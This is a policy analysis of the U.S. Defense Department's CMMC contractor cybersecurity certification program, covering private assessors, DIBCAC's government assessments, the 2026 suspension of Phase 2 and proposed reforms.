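The larger disagreement was about who should check the Cyber AB. The inspector general wanted the DoD to set up its own quality assurance for the authorization process. The DoD preferred to rely on ISO/IEC 17011, which requires a peer review. The inspector general's objection seems right, at least for the interim, because the Cyber AB was already authorizing firms and did not have to meet the standard for another two years. The program office also acknowledged that it did not review the authorization records for accuracy and completeness.

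### Authorized and accredited firms

Under the rule, an approved C3PAO is either authorized or accredited. An authorized firm has completed the steps above. An accredited firm has also shown the Cyber AB that it complies with ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, and with the DoD's additional requirements. Both may conduct assessments and issue certificates, and a contractor gets the same status from either.

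Authorization is meant to be temporary. The Cyber AB plans to start accrediting C3PAOs once it is itself recognized under ISO/IEC 17011. The rule gives each C3PAO 27 months from authorization to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, so a firm authorized in January 2025 has until April 2027. If the Cyber AB's recognition comes late, the firms authorized first will have little time left to become accredited.

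### The individual assessors

People enter the system as certified professionals by taking an approved course and passing an exam. They can then join an assessment team under the supervision of a certified assessor, who makes all the final determinations. To become certified assessors themselves, they must complete further training and pass another exam. eCFR's *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* also requires at least three years of experience in cybersecurity, one year in assessment or audit, and a qualification at the intermediate level of the DoD's framework for security assessors.

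Each assessment team needs a lead assessor, who must meet much stricter requirements than other assessors: five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit, plus a qualification at the advanced level.

Assessors must also pass a Tier 3 background investigation, which the government uses for sensitive positions that carry a moderate risk. Passing does not give them a security clearance. For people who are not eligible for a Tier 3 investigation, the DoD decides what counts as equivalent. The investigations take several months, and the Cyber AB says they have created a bottleneck. It has asked the DoD to accept commercial background checks instead. It argues that contractors' employees handle CUI every day without a Tier 3 investigation, while assessors will probably see no CUI in most assessments. But an assessor learns where a company's defenses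 are weak, and over a few years may learn this about dozens of defense suppliers.

The rule also protects what assessors learn about a contractor. Assessors may store or process assessment information only on equipment and services the C3PAO provides, inside the environment DIBCAC has assessed. They may look at evidence on the contractor's own systems, but they may not take notes about it on a personal laptop. An assessor can work with several C3PAOs, but must use the equipment of whichever firm is conducting the assessment. Assessors may not share what they learn with anyone not involved in the assessment.

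Until recently, a subsidiary of the Cyber AB, the Cybersecurity Assessor and Instructor Certification Organization (CAICO), certified all these people. It also produced the blueprints for courses and exams, and approved the publishers that wrote the course materials and the companies that taught the courses. In December 2025 the Cyber AB announced that it was transferring this role to ISACA, which already certified professionals in other fields. GAO reported that they planned to complete the transfer on April 1, 2026, and by August the Cyber AB was describing ISACA as the operator of the CAICO.

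Because of the transfer, one organization now approves the firms and another approves the people who work for them. The two organizations are not fully independent, because the Cyber AB must still ensure that the CAICO complies with ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify individuals.

### One assessment from contract to certificate

The Cyber AB publishes the four-phase procedure for Level 2 certifications, called the CMMC Assessment Process. In 2025 the Cyber AB's chief executive said that an update that December would align the document with the new contracting rule, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025).

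To be assessed, the manufacturer from the previous section that keeps its military drawings on a separate network finds a C3PAO on the Marketplace and signs an ordinary commercial contract with it. The manufacturer does not need the government's permission, and the two companies negotiate the price. Nobody who has helped the manufacturer prepare for a CMMC assessment in the past three years may take part in assessing it.

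In the first phase, a readiness check, the manufacturer hands over its system security plan, an equipment inventory and network diagrams. According to A-LIGN's *Breaking Down the CMMC Assessment Process*, the C3PAO reviews the plan, confirms the scope and puts together a team. This is the time to find scoping errors, such as a printer outside the separate network that also receives the drawings. The C3PAO then opens a record in eMASS, the DoD's database for assessment results, and uploads the planning information.

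The assessment team must include a lead assessor and at least one other certified assessor. A third certified assessor, who must be from outside the team, reviews the quality of its work. The Cyber AB has proposed reducing the total to two, so that a lead assessor could assess a small, well-organized company alone and one colleague could check the results.

In the second phase, the team works through the 320 assessment objectives. The assessors meet with the company every day to discuss progress and problems, so the company should hear about a likely failure well before the end.

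Most of this is manual work. The Cyber AB has suggested exploring AI tools to speed it up, although the ISO standards still require a person to make the final judgments. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) announced in April that ISO had published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17020. The Cyber AB says the new edition explicitly covers AI and remote tools, but the CMMC rule still refers to the 2012 edition.

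The manufacturer keeps its own evidence but must hash the files, according to DoD CIO's *CMMC eMASS*. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The codes go into the DoD's database, so if an investigator asks for the evidence four years later, anyone can recompute the codes and see whether the company has altered the files.

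Suppose the assessors ask for the log of physical access and nobody can find it. That requirement cannot go into a remediation plan, so the manufacturer would lose its certificate. But the compliance company Agency notes that assessors can re-evaluate a failed requirement until they deliver their findings report. The window is 10 business days, according to Ancitus' *The Assessment Process*, and the new evidence must show something that already existed. The assessors can therefore change the result to "met" if the log turns up in another building, but not if the company never kept one and starts it now.

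In the third phase, the quality reviewer checks that the results are accurate and complete before the C3PAO uploads them to eMASS. The reviewer also observes the team's conduct. The team presents its findings to the manufacturer at a closing meeting.

In the last phase, the C3PAO issues the certificate. The certificate lists the manufacturer, the C3PAO, the level, the date, and the government's identification codes for the company sites connected with the assessed systems. This phase also includes closing out any remediation plan. The C3PAO must keep its own records of the assessment for six years.

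A certificate covers the network as it was when the team examined it. According to the Cyber AB, a company that makes a significant change to a certified network must pay for another complete assessment, even if its three-year certificate has not expired. This discourages companies from modernizing their systems, even when the changes would improve security. The Cyber AB has proposed "delta" assessments, which would cover only the changes, but it believes the DoD would have to amend the rule to allow them.

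### Appeals

A contractor that disagrees with the outcome appeals first to the C3PAO that assessed it. A quality reviewer who works for the same firm but was not on the assessment team manages the appeal. If either side is dissatisfied, it can take the matter to the Cyber AB for a final decision. The C3PAO must upload the appeal, the records of the review and the decision to eMASS, where the DoD can see them.

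The program office keeps the right to review the Cyber AB's decisions, apparently including those on appeals. But the rule does not describe how a contractor would ask for such a review, so a company that loses at the Cyber AB cannot count on another hearing. A C3PAO that disputes DIBCAC's assessment of its own network must instead appeal in writing to DIBCAC within 21 days and identify the disputed requirements. A quality assurance team at DIBCAC considers the appeal.

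## The government's own assessors

DIBCAC is the DoD's own team of cybersecurity assessors. It belongs to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contracts once the DoD has signed them, and it began inspecting contractors in 2019, before the first version of CMMC came out. It has three separate jobs:

- It certifies contractors at Level 3.
- It assesses the networks of the Cyber AB and of firms that want to become C3PAOs.
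- It inspects contractors under contract clauses that are older than the current program.

Only DIBCAC may certify at Level 3 or assess a prospective C3PAO, according to DCMA's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*. The inspections have a different legal basis, the procurement clause DFARS 252.204-7020, so they could continue even if the DoD abolished CMMC.

### Inspections under the older clauses

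The DoD's method for checking compliance with NIST SP 800-171 has three types of assessment, in increasing depth. In a Basic assessment, the contractor scores itself. In a Medium assessment, the DoD says, its trained staff read the company's system security plan and look for descriptions that may not satisfy a requirement. A High assessment, on site or virtual, adds what DIBCAC (2020) called "over-the-shoulder" validation. For example, a Medium assessor would read the paragraph saying that administrators use multi-factor authentication, and a High assessor would also watch an administrator log in.

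The DoD expected cybersecurity staff from its program offices to carry out most Medium assessments during visits for other reasons, such as a design review. Spence (2022) listed Medium as well as High assessments among DIBCAC's work. An assessment covers the company's main systems for handling CUI, and every DoD office that buys from the company can use the result. The DoD's *NIST Requirement Notice* presents this as an alternative to assessing the company again for each contract.

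DIBCAC chooses which companies to inspect rather than taking volunteers. When the Department of Defense (DoD) published the program rule in 2024, it said that DIBCAC sets priorities based on which contractors support critical programs, on cyber threats and incidents, and on requests from DoD leaders. Any part of the DoD can request an inspection, and these requests are handled first. DIBCAC then picks the date and notifies the company.

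Planning an assessment usually takes three to six months, although the DoD can speed it up. A company with that much notice can fix a good deal, which helps security but also means that DIBCAC probably sees most networks in better condition than usual.

### What happens in a Level 3 assessment

To start a Level 3 assessment, the contractor emails DIBCAC and attaches its final Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO. DIBCAC then assesses the 24 additional requirements, uploads the results to eMASS and issues the Level 3 certificate.

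| | Level 2 certification by a C3PAO | Level 3 certification by DIBCAC |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The contractor | Nobody, since there is only one |
| Who pays the assessor | The contractor | The DoD |
| Access | Whatever the two companies' contract provides | Full access to facilities, systems and personnel, where the DoD's assessment clause applies |
| Where an appeal goes first | The same C3PAO | DIBCAC, within 21 days |
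| Who decides a further appeal | The Cyber AB | The rule provides for none |

The contractor must still pay for its own preparation and for the C3PAO assessment that comes first. It can refuse a C3PAO's request for access, but it then risks a finding of "not met" for lack of evidence.

The appeal process is weaker at Level 3 because DIBCAC conducts the assessment and one of its own teams considers the appeal. A contractor that disagrees with a C3PAO can take the dispute to a different organization. C3PAOs use the same process as Level 3 contractors to dispute DIBCAC's assessments of their own networks.

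Few companies have experience with this process. In Federal News Network's *Risk & Compliance Exchange 2026* (2026), an interview from May, DIBCAC's director, Nick DelRosso, said the first requests had started to arrive and "a few" assessments were scheduled. He hoped to use them to test the process before demand rose, which suggests that DIBCAC had completed few or none. The requests came about 18 months before Level 3 was due to become a routine requirement, because companies suspected they would need it and did not want to rush. Two months after the interview, the suspension removed the deadline they were preparing for.

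DelRosso also said that a company should get the same assessment from an east coast team as from a west coast one. *DIBCAC training strengthens defense industrial base* (Szoke, 2026) reports that DIBCAC brought its assessors together in spring 2026 for a week of training aimed at this consistency. Assessors cannot know every product a contractor might use. When they encounter an unfamiliar one, they work through the assessment objectives and ask the contractor to explain or demonstrate how the product meets each of them.

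### How DIBCAC can override a certificate

DIBCAC's findings take precedence over any CMMC status a company already holds, whether the company assessed itself or hired a C3PAO. If a C3PAO certifies a manufacturer in March, and in October an employee tells the DoD that the company has switched off multi-factor authentication, the CMMC program office sends DIBCAC to inspect the company.

If DIBCAC finds that the company no longer meets the requirements, the DoD marks the company as out of compliance in the Supplier Performance Risk System, even though its certificate has more than two years left. If the company is working on a contract that requires the status, the DoD can use the ordinary remedies for breach. The override provision, in section 170.6 of the rule (eCFR), does not mention a grace period for repairs.

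The rule does not specify how often DIBCAC should use this broad power, and it does not require random checks of certified companies. The override's deterrent effect therefore depends on how many people report problems and how many inspections DIBCAC can carry out.

### DIBCAC's findings so far

DIBCAC started with the companies most likely to do well. It launched a pilot at some of the DoD's largest contractors in June 2019, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. Darren King, its director at the time, wrote in *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC* that the first 16 assessments found strong programs that exceeded the minimum requirements. That October, DIBCAC turned to small and medium-sized suppliers. King acknowledged that some of them may not have understood or implemented the requirements.

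King gave one example of an inspection that helped. DIBCAC told a company what to correct, and soon afterwards the company had a cyber incident, which it detected and contained. King thought the company might not have noticed the incident without the inspection. That is plausible, but it is a single case described by someone who ran the inspections.

A critic of the suspension says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that DIBCAC often finds contractors 100 or 150 points below the score they reported. A company that reported a perfect 110 would then have a true score of 10 or minus 40. The claim is secondhand and came without data. DIBCAC also selects companies partly because of threats and incidents, so its results wouldn't show how accurate the average contractor's score is.

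The evidence about which requirements contractors fail is better. In the May interview, DelRosso said contractors struggle most with multi-factor authentication and federally validated encryption. Etactics' *Cyber AB September Town Hall* reports that the same two topped DIBCAC's list several years earlier, with encryption first.

Encryption is hard because it depends on what a company's software vendors offer. The company has to replace any product that does not support validated encryption. If a product does support it, someone still has to turn on the right mode and test it, because the change can break other parts of the system. Of the two gaps, only the encryption gap can go into a remediation plan.

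DIBCAC also spends time assessing C3PAOs. DoD officials told GAO that, as of December 2025, the Cyber AB had authorized 92 firms, another 14 had passed DIBCAC's assessment but were not yet authorized, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. DIBCAC had therefore passed at least 106 firms, and it may have assessed others that failed.

### The joint assessments

Before the program rule took effect, C3PAOs could not issue CMMC certificates, but the DoD let them gain experience through a voluntary program in which a C3PAO and DIBCAC assessed a contractor together. The teams followed DIBCAC's procedure for High assessments instead of the Cyber AB's draft procedure. Etactics reported that at a Cyber AB town hall, apparently in September 2022, a DIBCAC representative said the teams had finished three joint assessments but declined to discuss the outcomes. With so few companies involved, it would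 have been easy to guess which ones had done badly.

Contractors had a good reason to volunteer, because section 170.20 of the program rule converts a perfect score of 110 from an earlier High assessment, including a joint one, into Level 2 (C3PAO) status. The status lasts three years from the date of the original assessment, so the last converted statuses will expire by December 2027. DIBCAC must identify the qualifying assessments and check that the DoD's records show them correctly.

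The joint program gave C3PAOs practice and some contractors an early certificate. It was a poor test of whether private assessors reach the right answer on their own, because they worked alongside the government team. To test that, DIBCAC would have to assess the same network separately and compare the results.

### Government checks since the suspension

The Department of War's *About CMMC* gives no number, schedule or selection criteria for the "select government-led assessments" that the department kept as an option during the suspension. In practice, the phrase seems to mean that DIBCAC is continuing the inspections it was already doing. The compliance firm Summit 7 (2026) said in July that DIBCAC was still assessing critical suppliers. Another vendor, RADICL, also told contractors in *What the CMMC Phase II Pause Means for Your Compliance Program* that DIBCAC's assessments were continuing,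 but neither company gave a count.

The DoD has also pointed contractors to "Brilliant at the Basics", a list of ten basic standards for office and industrial systems. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes the list as a practical benchmark for the interim. The list does not replace the 110 requirements, which remain in companies' contracts, so a contractor that met only the ten standards would still be in breach.

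Kirsten Davies, the DoD's chief information officer, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Government inspections by DIBCAC do not solve this problem, because each one is also an assessment at a single point in time, and most suppliers may never have a second.

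### Could DIBCAC replace the private assessors?

This is very unlikely because the DoD expects roughly 80,000 contractors to need Level 2 certification. Certificates last three years, so assessors would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year.

King wrote that DIBCAC could conduct more than 100 assessments a year from October 2019. Its actual output appears to have been lower. It assessed 357 entities between July 2019 and October 2024, or about 68 a year, although that period includes the pandemic and the count may leave out repeat visits and assessments of C3PAOs. The table uses the higher figure of 100.

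| Companies to certify | Number | Assessments needed per year | Multiple of DIBCAC's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the DoD expects to need Level 2 certification | 80,000 | 26,667 | 267 |
| Medium and large companies only | 8,350 | 2,783 | 28 |
| A small group of critical suppliers | 300 | 100 | 1 |

At 100 assessments a year, DIBCAC would need 800 years to assess all 80,000 companies once. It may have grown since 2019, but even at 1,000 a year, it would assess fewer than 4 percent of the companies in each three-year cycle. The same assessors would also have to carry out Level 3 assessments. If only one percent of the companies needed Level 3, that would add about 267 assessments a year, though each would cover far fewer requirements than a full Level 2 assessment.

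The DoD could get more out of its own staff by relying on Medium assessments, which program offices can carry out without DIBCAC. These would catch companies whose security plans are obviously inadequate, but not companies whose plans describe protections they never installed, which is the main weakness of self-assessment.

DIBCAC is better suited to auditing a sample. If it chose 100 of the 80,000 companies at random each year, each company would have a 1 in 800 chance of an audit. That is a weak deterrent unless the penalties for a false score are severe. DIBCAC now concentrates on critical suppliers, which protects the most important information but gives nearly all the other companies even less reason to expect an audit.

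The DoD may end up somewhere in between. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports from October 2026 by the vendor Hive Systems, the DoD's reform task force discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form, but the DoD had not approved this. Government assessors could probably handle a few hundred critical suppliers, but if the narrower group included all 8,350 medium and large companies, the DoD would still need private firms or a DIBCAC many times its present size.

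## The dispute over mandatory outside certification

DIBCAC cannot inspect every contractor that holds CUI, so for most of them the DoD must choose between private certification and no outside check. The officials who suspended Phase 2 kept the 110 requirements but dropped, at least for now, the condition that a company prove to an outsider that it meets them before it can win a contract.

Some people want to keep mandatory certification. Others would rely on self-assessment with some government inspections, and a third group would bring certification back in a narrower or cheaper form. Many people hold parts of more than one position. The Cyber AB, for example, defends certification but wants the DoD to make a long list of changes.

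### The case for keeping certification

The main argument for mandatory outside certification is that the DoD relied for years on contractors' own claims of compliance, which were often wrong. A 2019 audit prompted CMMC, and in 2022 the DoD Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the NIST standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS. *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026) mentions industry assessments from the same period in which no company was fully compliant.

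This evidence is a limited measure of the whole industry. Ten contractors is a small sample, and a company violates the standard if it misses one of 110 requirements. A violation also doesn't prove that anyone lied, because before CMMC a contractor could openly list its gaps in a plan with no deadline. But McLaughlin and Rishikof say contractors did attest to protections they had not implemented, and the Cyber AB (2026) says they misreported their compliance to the DoD. At a minimum, the audits are a good reason to check a perfect self-reported score before accepting it.

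Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC at the DoD, wrote in Defense One's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that she built it because self-attestation was failing. In June 2025, as the department's acting chief information officer, she told companies to stop complaining about the program and said that China, Russia and other adversaries already knew too much (Breaking Defense, *'Stop doing that': Arrington pleads to industry to quit 'complaining' about CMMC*, 2025). In July 2026, her successor, Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase 2.

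A self-assessment can also be wrong when everyone involved is honest. The Cyber AB had to meet the 110 requirements on its own network, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the official one by DIBCAC. It blames a conflict of interest that most companies share. The IT staff who score the network are reporting on their own work, and their managers may see every gap as a failure. The admission suits the Cyber AB's case, but it is more believable because it is slightly embarrassing for an organization that supervises assessors.

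CMMC has probably made companies more tempted to overstate their scores. Under the older clauses, a company could report a score of 60, write a plan to improve, and still win a contract. Now it needs at least 88 and no serious gaps. Ramish and Prince (2026) point out in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that CMMC introduced both this stricter standard and the outside check on it, but the DoD paused only the check. So a company whose true score is 60 loses the contract if it reports that score, but may win it if it reports 110.

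Defenders of certification also argue that small suppliers need checking as much as large ones. A machine shop with 20 employees may hold the same drawing of a missile part as the prime contractor, so a thief could get it from either. CSIS agrees that the damage from stolen weapons data does not depend on the size of the company that lost it. A small supplier may also have a connection to a larger company's network, and hackers usually go for the weak links, as CSIS's *Does the Defense Department's New Approach to Industrial Base Cybersecurity* noted when CMMC still had five levels. The argument is convincing for any particular drawing, but it doesn't follow that the average small supplier is as valuable a target as a major prime contractor, since many hold little CUI or none.

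McLaughlin and Rishikof add that the two July memoranda discuss burdens and red tape at length but never mention China, Russia or espionage. Yet US and allied cyber agencies had warned in April 2026 that China was combining its intelligence, military and civilian security services in one continuous effort to steal data. McLaughlin and Rishikof object that the DoD counted the cost of compliance without counting the cost of theft. They don't predict that the suspension will cause a specific breach.

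The Cyber AB reaches the same conclusion by elimination. The DoD can let contractors assess themselves, inspect them itself, or have third parties certify them. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has failed and the DoD cannot build a large enough inspection force, which leaves certification. This is a fair argument against relying on self-assessment alone. However, the Cyber AB assumes that private assessors do better, and it ignores the option of using different methods for different contractors.

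Many supporters of mandatory outside certification earn money from it. C3PAOs sell assessments, and the Cyber AB collects fees from C3PAOs. The Cyber AB warns that this industry will "most surely" not survive another long break while the DoD rewrites the rule. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys that support the case for outside checks, but they come from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell security products or services to defense contractors. McLaughlin co-leads a law firm's cybersecurity practice and previously worked in military counterintelligence. The roughly 2,000 contractors that already have certificates would also benefit if their competitors needed one. The inspector general, whose audits are the best evidence for this position, has no such interest.

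### The case for suspending it

Davies wrote in her July memorandum, which Ramish and Prince quote, that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the DoD's need to expand the defense industrial base quickly. The DoD wants more weapons sooner. Many of the suppliers it hopes to attract are startups or commercial manufacturers that can stay in business without defense work. If they have to spend heavily before they can bid for a first contract, some will stay away and some existing suppliers will leave, so the DoD will have fewer factories to call on in a war.

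Under Secretary Michael Duffey said that industry could not build fast enough while "drowning in peacetime paperwork" (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). He expected the pause to keep some companies from having to leave the defense market. Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, said that compliance was becoming an "untenable barrier" for small businesses (SBA, 2026). She also defended the pause against the objection that AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Kelly Loeffler defends defense contractor cyber deregulation amid AI risks*).

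The burden does fall unevenly. CSIS explains that a company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete, while an established contractor already has both. Even McLaughlin and Rishikof accept that losing the smallest suppliers would be a national security problem in itself. The DoD therefore has to weigh the risk of losing information against the risk of losing suppliers.

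Davies also told reporters that there were too few assessors, according to SecureWorld's *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*. Defenders of the program dispute her figures. If she was right, the DoD would have had to delay purchases or excuse companies from the requirement, and CSIS thinks it might have needed many waivers. Companies that had paid for certificates would then have competed against companies that hadn't. This is probably the best practical argument for a pause, but it supports a delay until there are enough assessors more than a permanent return to self-assessment.

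Opponents of mandatory outside certification can have a commercial interest too. Without the mandate, companies that would have needed a certificate save the assessment fee, and those whose networks don't meet the security requirements can win contracts without an outside assessment.

The DoD had other complaints about CMMC. According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, the Cyber AB told C3PAOs in the week of the announcement that Davies's office had given it five reasons for the pause, including poorly defined CUI and outdated standards. Davies later said that CMMC did nothing to help a manufacturer keep its production line running through an attack, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). These are reasons to change the program's requirements. Removing the assessor doesn't make a production line safer, and adding requirements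 for factory equipment, which the Cyber AB also favors, would make compliance more expensive.

For now, the DoD relies on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". Income tax works similarly. People report their own income, the government audits a few of them, and penalties are supposed to keep the rest honest. But a tax authority can check returns against reports from employers and banks. The DoD has no equivalent source of information about a contractor's network and carries out few inspections, so the system depends heavily on whether contractors fear being caught lying.

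### The False Claims Act as a deterrent

The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A company can be liable for reckless disregard of the truth, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so a network administrator who knows that the reported score is false has a financial reason to speak up. The Act is therefore a stronger deterrent than one would expect from the small number of government inspections.

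The government has used the False Claims Act against defense contractors. MORSE Corp settled for $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation for $875,000. Hive Systems notes that a contractor can be liable for a false statement even if no breach follows. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that the risk of enforcement remains. Ramish and Prince think the risk may grow during the suspension, because a company must still affirm its Level 2 (Self) status to remain eligible for covered contracts, and any overstatement could make it liable.

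The Cyber AB counters that the DoD already has evidence that self-assessment fails "even under the presupposed deterrence" of the Act. The Act did apply to contractors throughout the period of the poor audit results, but the Justice Department did not start its initiative against cybersecurity fraud until October 2021, after the 2019 audit and shortly before the 2022 review. Contractors also did not have to file CMMC affirmations until the program took effect. The audits show that the threat of a lawsuit was too weak then, but not whether it is strong enough now.

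A more basic problem is that the Act provides a remedy only after the harm is done. Suppose a manufacturer reports a false score in January, hackers copy its drawings in March, and an employee comes forward two years later. The government may recover its money, but the hackers will still have the drawings. An assessor who examined the network before the contract award might have found the gap before the theft. The prospect of a lawsuit may still persuade other companies to report honestly, so this is an objection to relying on the Act alone.

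The Act also does little about honest mistakes. A small company that misunderstands the encryption requirement does not know that its score is wrong, so fear of a lawsuit won't lead it to correct the score. Meanwhile, EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, told the DoD that self-assessment backed by the Act would create "considerable litigation risk" even for universities that were trying to comply. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes the association's proposed remedy, a safe harbor for organizations that follow published guidance and document their efforts. That seems fair, but a loosely written safe harbor would weaken the main deterrent left during the suspension.

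### The legal objection to the suspension

McLaughlin and Rishikof also argue that the DoD may have acted unlawfully. An agency normally has to take public comments before it changes rules like the two behind CMMC, and the DoD issued the July memoranda without doing so. They concede that the DoD can slow down a schedule it set for itself. But in the memoranda the DoD also told contracting officers to remove certification requirements from contracts they had already signed, which looks more like changing the rule than delaying it.

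Supreme Court decisions require an agency that reverses its policy to acknowledge the change, give reasons, and consider those who relied on the old policy. Here they include the C3PAOs and the contractors that had paid to prepare for November 2026. The two writers find no discussion of them in the memoranda.

McLaughlin and Rishikof consider the ban on waivers the clearest defect, because the program rule lets certain officials decide waiver requests case by case and Davies told them to grant none. The ban may matter less in practice than they suggest, since few companies need a waiver from a requirement the DoD is removing. A court ruling that the suspension is unlawful might help only the companies that sued. McLaughlin and Rishikof expect Congress to be a more important check than the courts, and they say the DoD could answer much of the procedural objection by following its review with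 a proper rulemaking.

### Narrowing or redesigning certification

The most widely shared complaint is about CUI. Arrington writes in Defense One that one subcontractor may face a much heavier assessment than another doing almost the same job, because the requirement depends on someone's judgment about what counts as CUI. Some companies pay to protect information that isn't CUI, while others handle actual CUI under lighter requirements. She would have AI sort contract language first and a contracting official make the final decision.

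The DoD accepts much of this criticism. Harper reports that Davies's office acknowledged that industry sees inconsistent marking as a major operational problem, and listed proposals including "portion marking", or labeling the sensitive parts of a document separately. EDUCAUSE wants the DoD to stop putting CUI requirements into research contracts that are not expected to involve any. Prime contractors also contribute to the problem. CSIS says they often demand Level 2 from suppliers that have no CUI, in case they want to share some later.

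Better marking would save money without weakening the protection of real CUI, which makes it the most attractive of the reforms. It would also be slow, because thousands of program officials and prime contractors would have to mark documents more carefully, and they pay little of the cost when they mark too much.

Another approach is to help small companies pay. CSIS suggests ten-year SBA loans, which companies could repay through their contract rates, with forgiveness for those that meet performance targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. Arrington would open a federal loan program to all small businesses, including those with no defense work.

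Congress has considered more modest help. A 2024 bill would have let companies with fewer than 50 employees take 30 percent of their compliance costs, up to $50,000, off their tax bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Congress, DOD Can Help Small Businesses Meet New Cyber Rules*. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* describes a proposed $50 million grant program in the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. By the program rule's estimate, about 76,000 businesses would need a C3PAO assessment. Split evenly among them, the grant money would come to about $658 each, so it could make a real difference only if it went to a small fraction of them.

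Other proposals would make assessments cheaper or more useful:

- **Credit for other certifications.** The Cyber AB would let a company that has already passed an accredited security assessment skip the parts that overlap with CMMC. The DoD would publish a table matching the two sets of requirements, and the assessor would examine only the gaps.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Software can check every hour whether multi-factor authentication is still on, so it would catch a change that an assessor might not see for three years. It can't check whether staff escort visitors, and somebody still has to confirm that it covers the right systems. Both Davies and the Cyber AB favor moving in this direction.
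- **Shared secure systems.** The government or a prime contractor could host CUI for small suppliers, as the Cyber AB also suggests. This would suit an engineering consultant who only needs to read documents. A machine shop that has to load a drawing into a milling machine would still have equipment of its own to protect.
- **Simpler approval of cloud services.** PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file sharing to defense contractors, wants DIBCAC to review cloud services centrally and to tolerate minor gaps. More vendors could then enter the market, PreVeil among those that stand to gain.

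Universities ask for more flexibility than most contractors. Cummings writes that they often do defense research in open buildings shared with students and foreign collaborators, and that managing and documenting compliance often costs them more than the security measures. The DoD has reason to be careful about granting that flexibility, because the ten contractors that failed the inspector general's 2022 review were research contractors.

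The DoD's reform task force has considered several of these ideas. Federal News Network reported the task force's options on October 27, and Hive Systems summarized them. The table adds a likely drawback for each option.

| Option | Problem it addresses | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent guidance for assessors | Different assessors want different evidence | Does not reduce the cost of the security measures |
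| Better CUI marking | Companies protect information that isn't CUI | Depends on many separate DoD offices and prime contractors |
| Clearer explanations of which systems need protection | Assessments cover too much | Companies with unusual networks will still need advice |
| Credit for work under other frameworks | Companies prove the same thing twice | Other frameworks may not cover everything CMMC requires |
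| New timelines for fixing certain gaps | The 180-day limit is hard to meet | Longer deadlines leave gaps open for longer |
| A move to NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3 | The current standard is out of date | New costs for companies that already meet Revision 2 |
| A narrower restart of Phase 2 | Too many companies need an assessment at once | More companies continue to assess themselves |

The DoD had not approved any of these options when Hive Systems wrote at the end of October. The narrower restart most directly concerns mandatory certification, and its value would depend on how the DoD narrowed it. Exempting companies by size would leave out small suppliers that hold very sensitive drawings. Selecting them by the sensitivity of their information would require knowing who holds what, and the marking is currently too unreliable for that. The DoD would therefore do well to fix the marking first,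 or to start with a short list of programs whose suppliers it already knows.

### What respondents told the DoD

Davies said in September that more than half of those who answered the DoD's request for information supported putting Phase 2 on hold and seeking some reform. That figure doesn't show how many favor self-assessment, because supporters could include both people who want a six-month delay and better CUI marking and people who want to abolish certification.

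The seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy published, also invited complaints. The DoD asked companies to name their "most prohibitive cost drivers" and suggest ways to "drastically reduce costs", but not whether they wanted to keep outside certification. Respondents chose to take part, and some groups answered for many members, so the responses are not a poll of contractors.

Of the 997 responses that internal DoD summaries covered, only 509 came from the defense industrial base, according to Hive Systems, which cites a Federal News Network investigation. Davies has not said how opinion divided among contractors alone. She said assessors had asked how the DoD would now prove that contractors were following federal policy, a question she said "we need to resolve".

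### The facts that divide the two sides

Much of this disagreement comes down to three questions of fact.

How much suspending Phase 2 helps contractors depends on what kept them from getting certified. If it was the assessment fee or a shortage of assessors, the suspension removed the obstacle. If it was the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, the suspension does little for companies that intend to comply and mostly helps those that don't.

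Private assessors (C3PAOs) get their income from the companies they judge, which raises the question of whether they are reliable. If they pass companies that should fail, the DoD pays for certification through higher prices and gets false confidence. If they are careful and reach the same results as DIBCAC, relying on companies' own scores becomes much harder to defend.

Hackers may still get into a company even if an assessor correctly finds that it meets all 110 requirements. Certification is worth its cost only if it makes companies harder to hack.

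## Why so few contractors were certified

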